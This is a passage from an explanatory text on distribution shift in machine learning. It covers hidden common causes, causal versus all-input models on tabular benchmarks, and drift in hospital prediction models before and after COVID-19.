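In theory, anti-causal inputs are the riskiest to use, because the mechanism by which the label affects them can change between environments. Five tasks had such inputs. Used alone, these inputs predicted the label no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

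Methods that search for invariance didn't help either. In the eight tasks with enough training environments to run them, invariant risk minimisation and related methods never beat an ordinary model that used the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction returned any inputs in only one of six tasks. Another discovery algorithm identified the number of weeks someone worked in the past year as a cause of their unemployment, though the causation probably runs the other way.

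### How often P(Y | X) changes

An overall fall in accuracy doesn't show which part of the distribution has changed. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to identify that part for census and traffic data. They compared environments on a shared distribution, which gives weight only to inputs that are reasonably common in both. If a model does worse in the new environment on this shared distribution, P(Y | X) must have changed. The rest of the fall comes from the change in P(X). The table gives their results for seven shifts.

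| Prediction | Shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
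| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by changing the mix of ages, because they found almost no natural shift between places that came mainly from P(X). Among pairs of environments where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the change in P(Y | X) accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of cases. They give the figure as 80% in their introduction. They also give 169 as both the number of pairs with such a fall and the number of all possible pairs, so it isn't clear how many pairs the percentage covers. The percentage describes only pairs with a large fall in accuracy, and P(Y | X) may change much less where accuracy holds up.

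They suggest that tables differ from photographs in this respect. A person who labels a photograph sees the same pixels as the model, so the input contains nearly everything that determines the label. A census row leaves out most of what determines someone's income.

### A hidden cause that becomes rarer

Suppose that a model predicts whether someone has a high income (Y = 1) from whether they have a professional job (X = 1). Speaking fluent English (U = 1) helps people to get professional jobs and also raises their income directly, but the survey doesn't ask about it. The developer trains the model on the mainland, where half of the people are fluent, and then uses it on an island where 20% are. The invented mechanisms are the same in both places:

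P(X = 1 | U = 1) = 0.8 and P(X = 1 | U = 0) = 0.2,

P(Y = 1 | X, U) = 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.6U.

The model can't see U, so what it learns is an average over U:

P_e(Y | X) = Σ_u P(Y | X, U = u) P_e(U = u | X).

In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) use this formula to explain how invariance fails when some causes are unobserved. The first factor is a mechanism and has no subscript e. The weights in the second factor vary with the environment because they depend on how common U is.

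On the mainland, the share of professionals who are fluent is

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8,

so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78. On the island, the share is

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5,

so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60. A professional job leads to a high income less often on the island, although the job market there treats any given person exactly as the mainland's does.

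| | Mainland | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 50% | 20% |
| Professional job | 50% | 32% |
| High income | 50% | 28% |
| High income, among professionals | 78% | 60% |
| High income, among others | 22% | 14% |
| Professional job, among people with high incomes | 78% | 68% |

An analyst who sees only jobs and incomes will find that P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) have all changed. None of the four basic shifts fits, because each keeps one of these distributions fixed. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about hidden common causes in general.

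P(Y | X) would also have changed if fluency affected only income. But when U is a common cause of X and Y, P(Y | X) can change even if the distribution of U does not. Suppose half of the islanders are also fluent, but island employers ignore language, so half of the fluent islanders and half of the others have professional jobs. Half of the professionals are then fluent, and P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.60 again. In the graph, E now points only at X, but X is a collider between E and U, so E and Y are dependent given X. Without the hidden cause, this would have been covariate shift, and P(Y | X) would have stayed the same.

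Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues prove in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) that P(Y | X) can remain invariant when a hidden variable lies on the causal path from X to Y, as long as nothing shifts that variable directly. When the hidden variable is a common cause of X and Y, they can guarantee only a weaker property, that the equation for Y and the distribution of its noise are the same in every environment. The noise is correlated with X, so to use this property they need another variable that affects X and is unrelated to the hidden cause.

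### The graph without the hidden cause

If we include fluency (U) in the graph, we need only one arrow from E, to U. The other arrows are U → X, U → Y and X → Y. Conditioning on X and U blocks every path from E to Y, so P(Y | X, U) is stable. The graph also implies that the job market is the same in both places.

If we leave fluency out, we need arrows from E to both X and Y, and a double-headed arrow between X and Y to represent the hidden cause. Every pair of nodes is then linked, so the graph implies no conditional independences, and any two joint distributions of jobs and incomes would fit it.

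It also can't distinguish a rarer hidden cause from a changed mechanism. Consider a rival model in which fluency plays no role. Professional jobs are less common on the island, and the mechanism for income differs:

P(Y = 1 | X) = 0.22 + 0.56X on the mainland,

P(Y = 1 | X) = 0.135 + 0.465X on the island.

This reproduces the jobs and incomes in both places (up to rounding). But if a training scheme gave people professional jobs, their chance of a high income would rise by 56 points on the mainland and 46 or 47 on the island under the rival model, and by 20 points in both places under the original. As with language skill in Los Angeles and New York, a larger sample wouldn't help tell the two models apart.

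More environments might help if we make an assumption about U, such as that it has only two values. Every region's joint distribution of X and Y is then a weighted average of the same two distributions, one for fluent people and one for everyone else, so the regions must lie on a straight line. For example, in a third region where 68% of people have professional jobs, 71.6% must have high incomes, and any other figure would refute the model. However, the graph doesn't specify how many values U has, and a hidden cause with four values could fit any data on two yes-or-no variables.

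The case that inspired the example is the best evidence that a missing variable matters in practice. Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose P(Y | X) differed most between California and Puerto Rico, and found that many were college graduates in business and education. They guessed that language was involved and added a measure of English proficiency from the census survey to the inputs. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

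That is a large improvement from one variable, but it doesn't show that English proficiency is a *common* cause, since a variable that affected only income could have had the same effect. Adding English proficiency also did not significantly improve a model moved from California to South Dakota, where accuracy fell by 9.9 points in the original test, so something else presumably differs there. Liu and colleagues also needed labelled data from Puerto Rico to find the affected group, so a developer who knew nothing about the new environment couldn't have repeated this.

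### Inputs that stand in for the hidden cause

Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden common causes explain why using every input works so well. An input that neither causes the label Y nor results from it can still carry information about U. They call such an input *informative* if it remains related to Y within an environment, given the causally related inputs. They give a proof that adding informative inputs reduces how much information the environment provides about Y beyond what the inputs provide. In their setting, the environments differ only in the distribution of U.

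Suppose the survey in the example records whether people filled in the form in English, and that this matches their fluency 90% of the time in both places. A model trained on the mainland predicts a high income for 88% of professionals who used English and 48% of those who didn't. The correct figures on the island are 84% and 36%, so the model is off by 4 and 12 points, whereas the model without this input was off by 18. Including the language of the form therefore improves the predictions on the island, although it has no effect on income.

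The benefit depends on E having no arrow to the new input. Suppose instead that half of the islanders are fluent, as on the mainland, but the island prints its forms only in English. Everyone then answers in English, so the model predicts a high income for 88% of professionals. The correct figure is 78%, which the model would have predicted without the new input.

Reddy and colleagues compared Nastl and Hardt's sets of inputs on eight of the tasks, without tuning each method's settings. The table gives average accuracy in new environments.

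| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (protects the worst-served group) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalises unequal errors) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

These figures support the argument less than they seem to. Boosted trees, the most accurate method, gained 6.8 points when the arguably causal inputs were added to the causal ones, but only 0.3 more when all the others were added. Three of the five methods did slightly worse with all the inputs than with the arguably causal ones. Most of the improvement may therefore come from further causes of the label rather than from non-causal stand-ins for a hidden cause.

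Their evidence that hidden common causes are present in these datasets is also weak. They estimate the four kinds of change in each dataset, find all of them, and take this as a sign of a shift in a hidden common cause. But a compound shift with nothing hidden would also produce all four. For seven of the eight datasets, their estimate of the information that the environment adds about the label, given the inputs, is about 2. Those estimates can't be right, because a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit of information.

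### Choosing the inputs to suit the environment

If a stand-in helps under some shifts and harms under others, a developer would like to know which kind of shift has occurred. Zuo and Wang propose to work this out from the inputs alone, before anyone in the new environment has a label. Their basic example has an observed cause C₂, a hidden cause C₁ and a stand-in X:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise,

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

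where both causes and both noise terms have variance 1. A model that uses only C₂ has an average squared error of 2. Adding X lowers this to 1.5, because X + C₂ is a noisy measurement of C₁.

If the average of C₁ rises by 2 in a new environment, the error becomes 6 without X and 2.5 with it, so X is more useful than before. If X becomes noisier instead, its advantage shrinks and disappears when the variance of its noise reaches 3. Above 3, a model that uses only the observed cause, C₂, does better. A developer can detect the extra noise without labels, because it increases the variance of X and weakens its correlation with C₂.

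Their method learns such signs from many training environments:

1. For each candidate set of inputs, train a model on the pooled data.
2. In each training environment, record which of these models has the lowest error.
3. Train a classifier to predict the best set from a summary of the environment's inputs, such as their averages, spreads and correlations.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary and use the model that the classifier picks.

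This requires two assumptions. The first is that the summary contains enough information to determine the best set of inputs. This assumption fails if a change in the hidden cause and a change in the stand-in affect the inputs in similar ways, because the two changes require different sets of inputs. The second is that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. In simulations with 100 training environments for each kind of change, the method picked the best set 97% of the time. When the training environments contained only weak changes, this dropped to about 79%.

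On the census income data, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as the environments, the method had a lower average error than ordinary regression and anchor regression. Zuo and Wang describe the improvement as modest and attribute this to the small number of environments, but many developers have far fewer than 51.

A small number of labelled cases from the new environment would make the choice easier. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* calculates how many are needed for linear regression. Suppose a developer has n labelled cases and k candidate models, each trained on a different set of inputs. The developer can reliably benefit from the best candidate if its error is lower than the others' by more than roughly log(k)/n, provided there is plenty of training data and the change in the distribution of the inputs is limited. If the difference in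 error is much smaller, no method can reliably exploit it.

Which cases the developer labels can also matter. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data. Accuracy improved more when they chose these people from the group whose P(Y | X) differed most than when they chose them at random.

### Estimating the shift in the hidden cause

Stand-ins, or proxies, can also help a model adapt to a new environment. Reddy and colleagues describe methods for this by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and by Tsai and colleagues, which borrow techniques for estimating causal effects when common causes are hidden. Their basic assumption is that P(X, Y | U) is the same in every environment and only the distribution of U changes.

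The fluency example shows how useful this assumption can be. If we have labelled data from the mainland and the island, we can predict incomes in a new region where we know only that 41% of people have professional jobs, which is halfway between the island's 32% and the mainland's 50%. Since all three regions lie on one line, the new region's joint distribution of job and income must be halfway too. The share of people who have both a professional job and a high income is 39% on the mainland and 19.2% on the island, so it must be 29.1% in the new region. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is therefore 29.1/41, or about 71%. We can calculate this without measuring fluency or knowing that it is the hidden cause.

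Here X is the proxy, because we can infer how common U is from the share of professionals. This is enough only because U has two values. If it had three, we would need labelled data from a third region and at least one more measured variable, such as the language of the form, that depends on U differently from X.

The proxies must also respond to U in the same way everywhere, which fails when the island prints only English forms. If the new region contains a value of U that the others lack, the data provide no basis for predicting those people's incomes. Reddy and colleagues mention a method by Prashant and colleagues that trains a separate part of the model for each value of U. That method explicitly assumes that no new values appear and that the proxies are discrete.

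These assumptions are hard to check because they concern a variable that nobody has recorded. An analyst with labelled data from extra regions could at least test whether those regions are consistent with the assumptions. But if the target has no labels, the analyst must assume, without being able to check, that only U has changed there.

### Other explanations for Nastl and Hardt's result

Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some inputs, which could explain why the causal inputs did so badly even without hidden common causes. To check this, they trained another 468,000 models. They removed the causal inputs one at a time, added the remaining inputs one at a time to the arguably causal ones, and tried 500 random sets of inputs for every task.

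Almost none of the smaller sets of inputs beat the full set in the new environment. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. Every set that did better left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding. That skill obviously affects whether the pupil answers correctly, so these exceptions don't support the case for causal inputs, and Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for them.

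The checks make it unlikely that one misplaced input is responsible. They are weaker evidence against several misplaced inputs at once, because 25 inputs form over 33 million possible sets, and 500 random ones could easily miss a good one.

A more serious problem is that the causal sets are incomplete by design. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict rule may exclude real causes. In theory, a model has good worst-case performance if it uses *all* the direct causes of the label, but five inputs out of 7,491 can't be all the recorded causes of death in hospital. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test. In 15 of the 16 tasks, accuracy fell by an indistinguishable amount for these sets and for the full set, so leaving out the non-causal inputs didn't make models noticeably more stable.

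Another explanation is that the shifts were too mild. The guarantee for causal inputs covers arbitrarily large changes in the inputs, but when the changes are small, a model that also uses unstable information can do better, as in the bicycle data. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, the causal inputs performed better only after a strong shift. Some of the real shifts were certainly mild, such as the one in the unemployment task, where accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

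Liu and colleagues provide some indirect support. They took five datasets that researchers often use to compare groups by race and sex, trained a model on the largest group in each, and compared its errors on the smallest group with those of the best model trained on the smallest group itself. The difference was small in all five. This comparison is more informative than a fall in accuracy, because accuracy can also fall when the new group is harder for any model to predict.

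But mild shifts can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy of boosted trees with all inputs fell from 85.2% to 77.0% across the eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues used. If this drop came mainly from changes in P(Y | X), as in Liu and colleagues' data, the causal inputs would offer little protection even against large shifts. The guarantee depends on the relation between the label and its recorded causes staying the same, and a shift in a hidden cause changes that relation.

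The measure of success may matter as well. Nastl and Hardt point out that if environments are reweighted versions of one another, the best yes-or-no prediction for each person is the same in all of them, so the developer should find the best predictor that uses all the inputs. This is correct if the weights depend only on the inputs, which is covariate shift. If the weights also depend on the label or on a hidden cause, P(Y | X) changes, but the best yes-or-no prediction may stay the same.

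The fluency example is such a case. The best rule in both places is to predict a high income only for professionals, and it is right for 78% of people in each. Someone who measured only accuracy would see no shift, although the predicted probability for professionals is 18 points too high on the island. The best rule would change only if fewer than about 11% or more than about 89% of people were fluent. Comparing accuracy can therefore make a model with unstable probabilities look robust. Nastl and Hardt repeated their analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, but that measure also ignores how far off the probabilities are.

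Finally, the mechanisms themselves may differ. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists rarely expect causal relations to be universal. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, for example, but had much less effect in California. An unrecorded difference between the two school systems might explain this, but it may be impossible to tell from the recorded variables alone, as the rival model of jobs and incomes showed.

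Nastl and Hardt conclude that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods succeed, and they suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital as a promising candidate. In the asthma case, researchers knew which decision had produced the misleading pattern, but none of the 16 tasks was chosen because of a known change in one mechanism.

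## Hospital records before and after COVID-19: a label standing for a hidden process in time

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is one of the few shifts in hospital data whose date everyone knows. Butler and colleagues count the pandemic among the sources of shift that are easy to locate. An analyst can label records "before" and "after", use these labels as the two values of E, and draw arrows from E to every variable that differs. But this single label stands for changes in infections, admissions, treatment, testing and coding that happened at different times and speeds.

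### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. They trained a model on records up to 2018 to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Its 91 inputs included laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports.

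Deaths enter the records too late for prompt monitoring, so the researchers looked for shifts without using data on deaths. They tested whether the model's predictions had the same distribution in two groups of patients, such as those from two periods. This method can't detect a change in how likely patients with given test results are to die.

It found shifts between age groups, between types of hospital, and at one hospital when the numbers of two types of blood test changed. After the blood test changes, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A new version of a third blood test at two hospitals caused no detectable shift.

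Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with the time before it. But when they moved a 14-day window through the same records, they found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Presumably, averaging over the whole pandemic had hidden a few unusual weeks.

They also simulated updating the model whenever monitoring detected a shift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and the best version used only the latest 60 days of data. They report that it raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a model that was never updated. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the model without updates would have averaged at most 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. That is hard to reconcile with finding no overall shift, so the improvement is more credible than its reported size.

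### Changes that faded and changes that lasted

Giving E only two values, before and after COVID-19, leaves out much of how surgical records from Munich changed over time. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) divided these records into five periods in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*.

| | June 2014 – March 2020 | First wave, April – May 2020 | June – September 2020 | Second wave, October 2020 – May 2021 | June – October 2021 |
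|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 18.0% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| Operations outside normal hours | 7.3% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Consultations before surgery (median) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No severity score on record | 29.2% | 19.5% | 16.3% | 15.8% | 15.1% |

Operations outside normal hours rose and then returned to their old level, while consultations rose and stayed higher. The share of patients without a severity score kept falling, but the first column is an average over almost six years, so the fall may have begun well before the pandemic. A graph with one environment node represents all of these changes in the same way.

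Other hospitals had similar mixtures of changes. NHS emergency departments had 57% fewer attendances in April 2020 than a year earlier. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) found that the patients who still came to Southampton's emergency department were older and more often needed admission, and that staff recorded vital signs for more of them. The AUROC of a model that predicted admission fell from 0.856 to 0.826. Breathing rate became more important to the model's predictions for a few weeks, probably because procedures or record-keeping changed. How patients arrived also became more important and stayed so, because fewer people walked in.

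Treatment and immunity kept changing after the first wave. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* warns that a model trained on COVID-19 patients from before vaccination would greatly overestimate the risk of death after it. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* tested a model on 1,618 patients in Barcelona, all of whom would have the label "after". The model's average predicted risk of death rose from 18.1% in the first wave to 23.5% in the third, but the actual death rate stayed near 20%.

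A change in who gets tested can produce a shift by itself. Suppose 1,000 people are infected, 200 of them are severely ill, and 40 of those 200 die. If a hospital tests only the severely ill, 20% of its confirmed cases die. If it tests everyone, 4% do, although no one's health has changed. Butler and colleagues describe a similar effect in cancer care, where more sensitive tests change the stage of disease assigned to some patients. New diagnosis codes, such as the one for COVID-19, also change the records.

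Not every model got worse. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed several models at different hospitals and found that their AUROCs stayed stable over the years. The predicted probabilities for delirium and sepsis varied in accuracy, but not enough to make the models clearly less useful for decisions. But steady performance doesn't mean the data stayed the same. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which studied chest X-rays as COVID-19 emerged, concluded that performance is a poor guide to whether the inputs have shifted.

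### Why the date is not a cause

An arrow from the date to admissions stands for unmeasured conditions at that date, such as the level of infection, people's immunity and the rules about who should stay at home. The date itself does not cause anyone to catch the virus. These conditions can differ between places on the same date, and they can occur again at other times.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, studied 589,310 emergency visits to a Perth-area hospital from 2016 to 2023. They trained a model on the first two years to predict which patients would need admission. Its performance declined mainly between 2020 and 2022, and its worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave. By then, 94% of residents had received at least one dose of vaccine. An analyst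 who assumed that "after" meant the same in Perth as in Toronto would have expected the model to perform worst almost two years earlier, in an unvaccinated population.

A score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses shows the opposite problem, a change that may be wrongly attributed to the pandemic's date. The score estimates a veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, calculated it each December for more than five million people.

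| Score calculated in | Died or went into hospital within 90 days | Same outcome among those flagged as high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| December 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| December 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% |

Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the pandemic. But the 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, and most of them had passed before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. The larger part of the decline is in that row, so something other than the pandemic probably contributed to it. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018 to measure gradual change and 2019 with 2020 to measure sudden change, so neither comparison includes the change from 2018 to 2019.

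They also retrained the score without the inputs that had shifted most, but the decline was no smaller. They suggest that many inputs changed together, because people who see a doctor less often also have fewer laboratory tests.

If a hospital measured the conditions behind the date, such as the level of infection, it could add them to the graph. Part of the arrow from E to admissions would then become E → infection level → admissions. If no other path from E to admissions is open, the relation between infection level and admissions is stable, and the hospital can use it in any later month for which it knows the level. It can't do this with the date alone, because next month's date isn't in the training data.

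### Three forecasts from one graph

Two hospitals have no natural order, but two periods do, and a developer usually cares about the period that comes next. Suppose a hidden level H averages 0 in the first period and 1 in the second. A hospital's daily admissions X average 100 + 20H, so they rise from 100 to 120. The graph is E → H → X. To forecast the third period, we need to know how H develops, for example by the rule

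H_{t+1} = ρH_t + d + shock,

where ρ is the share of the level that carries over to the next period and d is a steady drift. The table gives three versions of this rule, with no new shock in the third period.

| | ρ | d | Shock in period 2 | H in period 1 | H in period 2 | H in period 3 | Admissions in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting jump | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 120 |
| Steady trend | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 140 |
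| Passing shock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

All three produce the same data in the first two periods. Giving each period its own node, H₁ → H₂ → H₃, doesn't distinguish the three, because the arrows don't show how much of the level carries over. Stable predictions remain valid in the third period however H develops.

Retraining on the second period assumes a lasting jump, and keeping the old model assumes a passing shock. Pooling both periods gives an average level of 0.5, which is wrong in all three cases.

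Andonov and colleagues trained models to predict deaths around surgery, with and without data from the first wave of COVID-19, and compared them on patients from the following four months. Including the first-wave data lowered the AUROC from 0.931 to 0.907 for boosted trees and from 0.907 to 0.747 for a neural network. They conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, because the changes in the data may be temporary.

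The evidence for this is suggestive at best. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the second training set, and only 61 patients died during the four-month test period. The second neural network also did worse on held-out patients from its own training period (0.877, against 0.942 for the first), so it may have been a poor model. By the second wave, the two versions of the boosted trees performed almost equally again, at 0.944 and 0.942.

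In Perth, where the changes built up over years, retraining clearly helped. The original model's daily forecast of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 beds, compared with 4 to 4.5 for models retrained every three or six months. The retrained models' errors still grew over time. Williams and colleagues point out that each retraining used all the earlier data, so a large recent change had little weight.

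Kolla and colleagues recommend adjusting a model's output probabilities after small, frequent shifts and retraining it after large, lasting ones. The advice is sensible, but in April 2020 nobody could tell from the records which changes would last.

### Pooling many periods

With more than two periods, the data can show whether a change lasted, faded or continued. But the environment node E becomes less informative as the number of periods grows, because it has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between *any* two periods. Suppose a hospital's graph has 12 mechanisms, and a different one changes each month. Neighbouring months differ in only one mechanism, but after a year E has arrows to all 12 variables, and no choice of inputs gives a stable prediction.

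Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, show that comparing environments in pairs preserves information that pooling them loses. The hypothesis in the title is that only some mechanisms, typically few, change between environments. The outbreak and the pollen season from the earlier examples can illustrate the method if one follows the other.

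| | Period 1 | Period 2 (outbreak) | Period 3 (outbreak and pollen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Symptom among the sick | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Symptom among the healthy | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Symptom overall | 18% | 50% | 60% |
| Disease among people with the symptom | 50% | 90% | 75% |

In the pooled data, E has arrows into both disease and symptom, so we can't tell which causes the other. But we can count how many factors change between each pair of periods. If disease causes the symptom, the factors are P(disease) and P(symptom | disease). One changes between periods 1 and 2, one between periods 2 and 3, and both between periods 1 and 3, for a total of four. If the symptom causes the disease, the factors are P(symptom) and P(disease | symptom). Both change between every pair, for a total of six.

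Perry and colleagues call this count the Mechanism Shift Score. Under faithfulness, every change in a true mechanism also changes the corresponding factor of any wrong graph, so no graph can score lower than the true one. They also prove that, with enough environments, the true graph almost certainly has the lowest score of all the graphs that imply the same independences, provided that each mechanism sometimes changes and sometimes doesn't.

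In simulations with six variables, where half of the mechanisms changed in each environment, the pairwise method found the whole graph once it had enough environments. With that many environments, a standard method applied to the pooled data found no more arrow directions than it could have from a single environment. On measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions, most of the arrows the pairwise method found matched the accepted network.

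A pandemic is a hard case for this method. If a lockdown changes both who is ill and how staff record symptoms, and nothing else changes before or after, any two periods differ in both factors or in neither, so both graphs get the same score. The theory also assumes that a change in one mechanism gives no information about changes in the others, but a lockdown changes many at once. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity is hard to verify, and that the analyst must already know where one environment ends and the next begins.

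Small changes are a further complication, because almost every mechanism differs a little between months, and a large enough sample will reveal these differences. Perry and colleagues suggest that their method may still work if only a few changes are big enough to detect. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (Garg, Stettler and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a statistical model by ruling out changes too small to detect in a limited sample.

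Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that three environments can be enough to recover the graph without sparse change, even if E points at every variable. They assume that the function in each variable's equation stays the same and only the noise changes. Their proof requires that every variable's noise change and that there be no hidden common causes. They tested the method only on synthetic data. Hospital records from the pandemic probably violate the assumptions of fixed functions and no hidden common causes.

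### Hidden causes that depend only on time

Another way to deal with a hidden common cause is to assume that the date determines it. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019) calls this assumption pseudo causal sufficiency. The hidden cause must have a single value throughout each environment or, if time is continuous, be a smooth function of time. Holding E fixed then also fixes the hidden cause, so it can't create a dependence between variables within a period.

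The assumption is plausible for a rule that applies to every patient in a given week, such as a ban on routine surgery. It fails for immunity, because vaccinated and unvaccinated patients arrive on the same day. The date determines what share of patients is immune, but not which ones. So immunity is a hidden common cause that varies within each environment, like fluency in English in the census example.

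*CDANs* (2023) applies the smooth version to time series. The method first finds which earlier values affect each variable, then adds time as an extra variable and looks for mechanisms that change with it. Smoothness suits a slow change, such as an ageing population, but not a lockdown that begins overnight. Even if the hidden cause is a smooth function of time, its past values limit only its near future, so a curve that has risen for three months may keep rising or start to fall.

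### Modelling the hidden process

To forecast further ahead, we need a model of how the hidden state changes. Much recent research assumes that hidden variables z_t evolve over time and produce the observed data through a function, x_t = g(z_t). The aim is to recover z_t and the causal relations among its components from x_t alone. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026), which models how cells respond to treatments over time, notes that such recovery is generally impossible without further assumptions.

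Differences between environments can supply the missing information. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) assumes that the hidden state develops differently across environments, but that g stays the same. Comparing the probability of the same observation in two environments therefore cancels the part due to g and leaves only a part that depends on the hidden process. If the environments vary enough, this identifies the hidden variables and their causal relations, both within a moment and from one moment to the next.

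Even then, "identify" has a limited meaning. *TRACE* (2026), which covers continuously changing mechanisms, defines a hidden process as identifiable if one can recover its variables up to their order and a stretching of each one's scale. "The trend continues" therefore isn't a definite forecast until someone chooses the scale on which the trend is steady. On the scale used above, a level that rises from 0 to 1 reaches 2 if it takes the same step again. On the equally valid scale 2^H, the level rises from 1 to 2, and the same step again takes it to 3, which is 1.58 on the original scale.

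Other recent results relax some assumptions and keep others:

- *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) allows several layers of hidden variables, but guarantees only that one can recover each layer as a block, not the separate variables in it.
- *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (2026) covers events that can happen at any moment, as infections do, and doesn't require that the observations determine the hidden state exactly. Most earlier work assumed regular time steps and a function g that one can invert.
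- *Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations* (2026) recovers causal relations between brain regions from indirect signals, on the assumption that nothing else hidden affects several regions at once.

The environments can also be hidden. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) describes a method that treats the environment as an unobserved state that switches at random, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose the hidden level is 0 in a calm week and 1 during a wave, and that a wave has a 70% chance of lasting another week. During a wave, the forecast for the next week is then 0.7, which lies between the forecasts for a lasting jump and a passing shock. Estimating the 70% requires records of many waves, because records with one calm period followed by one wave contain no information about how waves end.

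Garg and colleagues show that a model of hidden causes can give sensible results on real data, though they used countries rather than periods as environments. They analysed answers to the World Values Survey from 2017 to 2022, assuming that a few hidden variables produce the answers in the same way in every country. The model found variables that they interpret as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism, and the first two influence the third. This agrees with an established account of cultural differences, but nobody knows the true hidden variables. The model did recover the hidden structure that Garg and colleagues had built into a partly artificial version of a US survey.

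Hospital records would not easily satisfy the assumption that the hidden state always produces the data in the same way. During the pandemic, hospitals changed whom they tested and what they recorded, so the same level of infection produced different records in different months. States that are absent from the training data are also a problem. A model fitted to Toronto's records up to August 2020 could learn what a calm month and a wave look like, but not what a wave looks like in a vaccinated population, such as Perth's in early 2022.

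## Infection across regions and models that change their own data: environments that influence one another

Infection reached Perth from other places, and none of the graphs so far has an arrow for that. A causal graph with an environment node describes one unit at a time, such as one patient or one region. An arrow from vaccination to infection means that a person's vaccination affects that same person's infection. To learn from many units, analysts also assume that the units are independent once we know which environment each comes from. Emmenegger, Spohn and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect estimation with observational network data using machine learning*, note that causal methods usually assume independent units, and that this assumption is often questionable because units interact.

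Interference occurs when one unit or environment affects the outcomes of another. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) distinguishes three forms. In direct interference, one person's treatment affects another's outcome. In contagion, one person's outcome affects another's. In allocational interference, the treatment puts people into groups whose members then affect one another, as when a school assigns pupils to classes.

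### Infection in two regions

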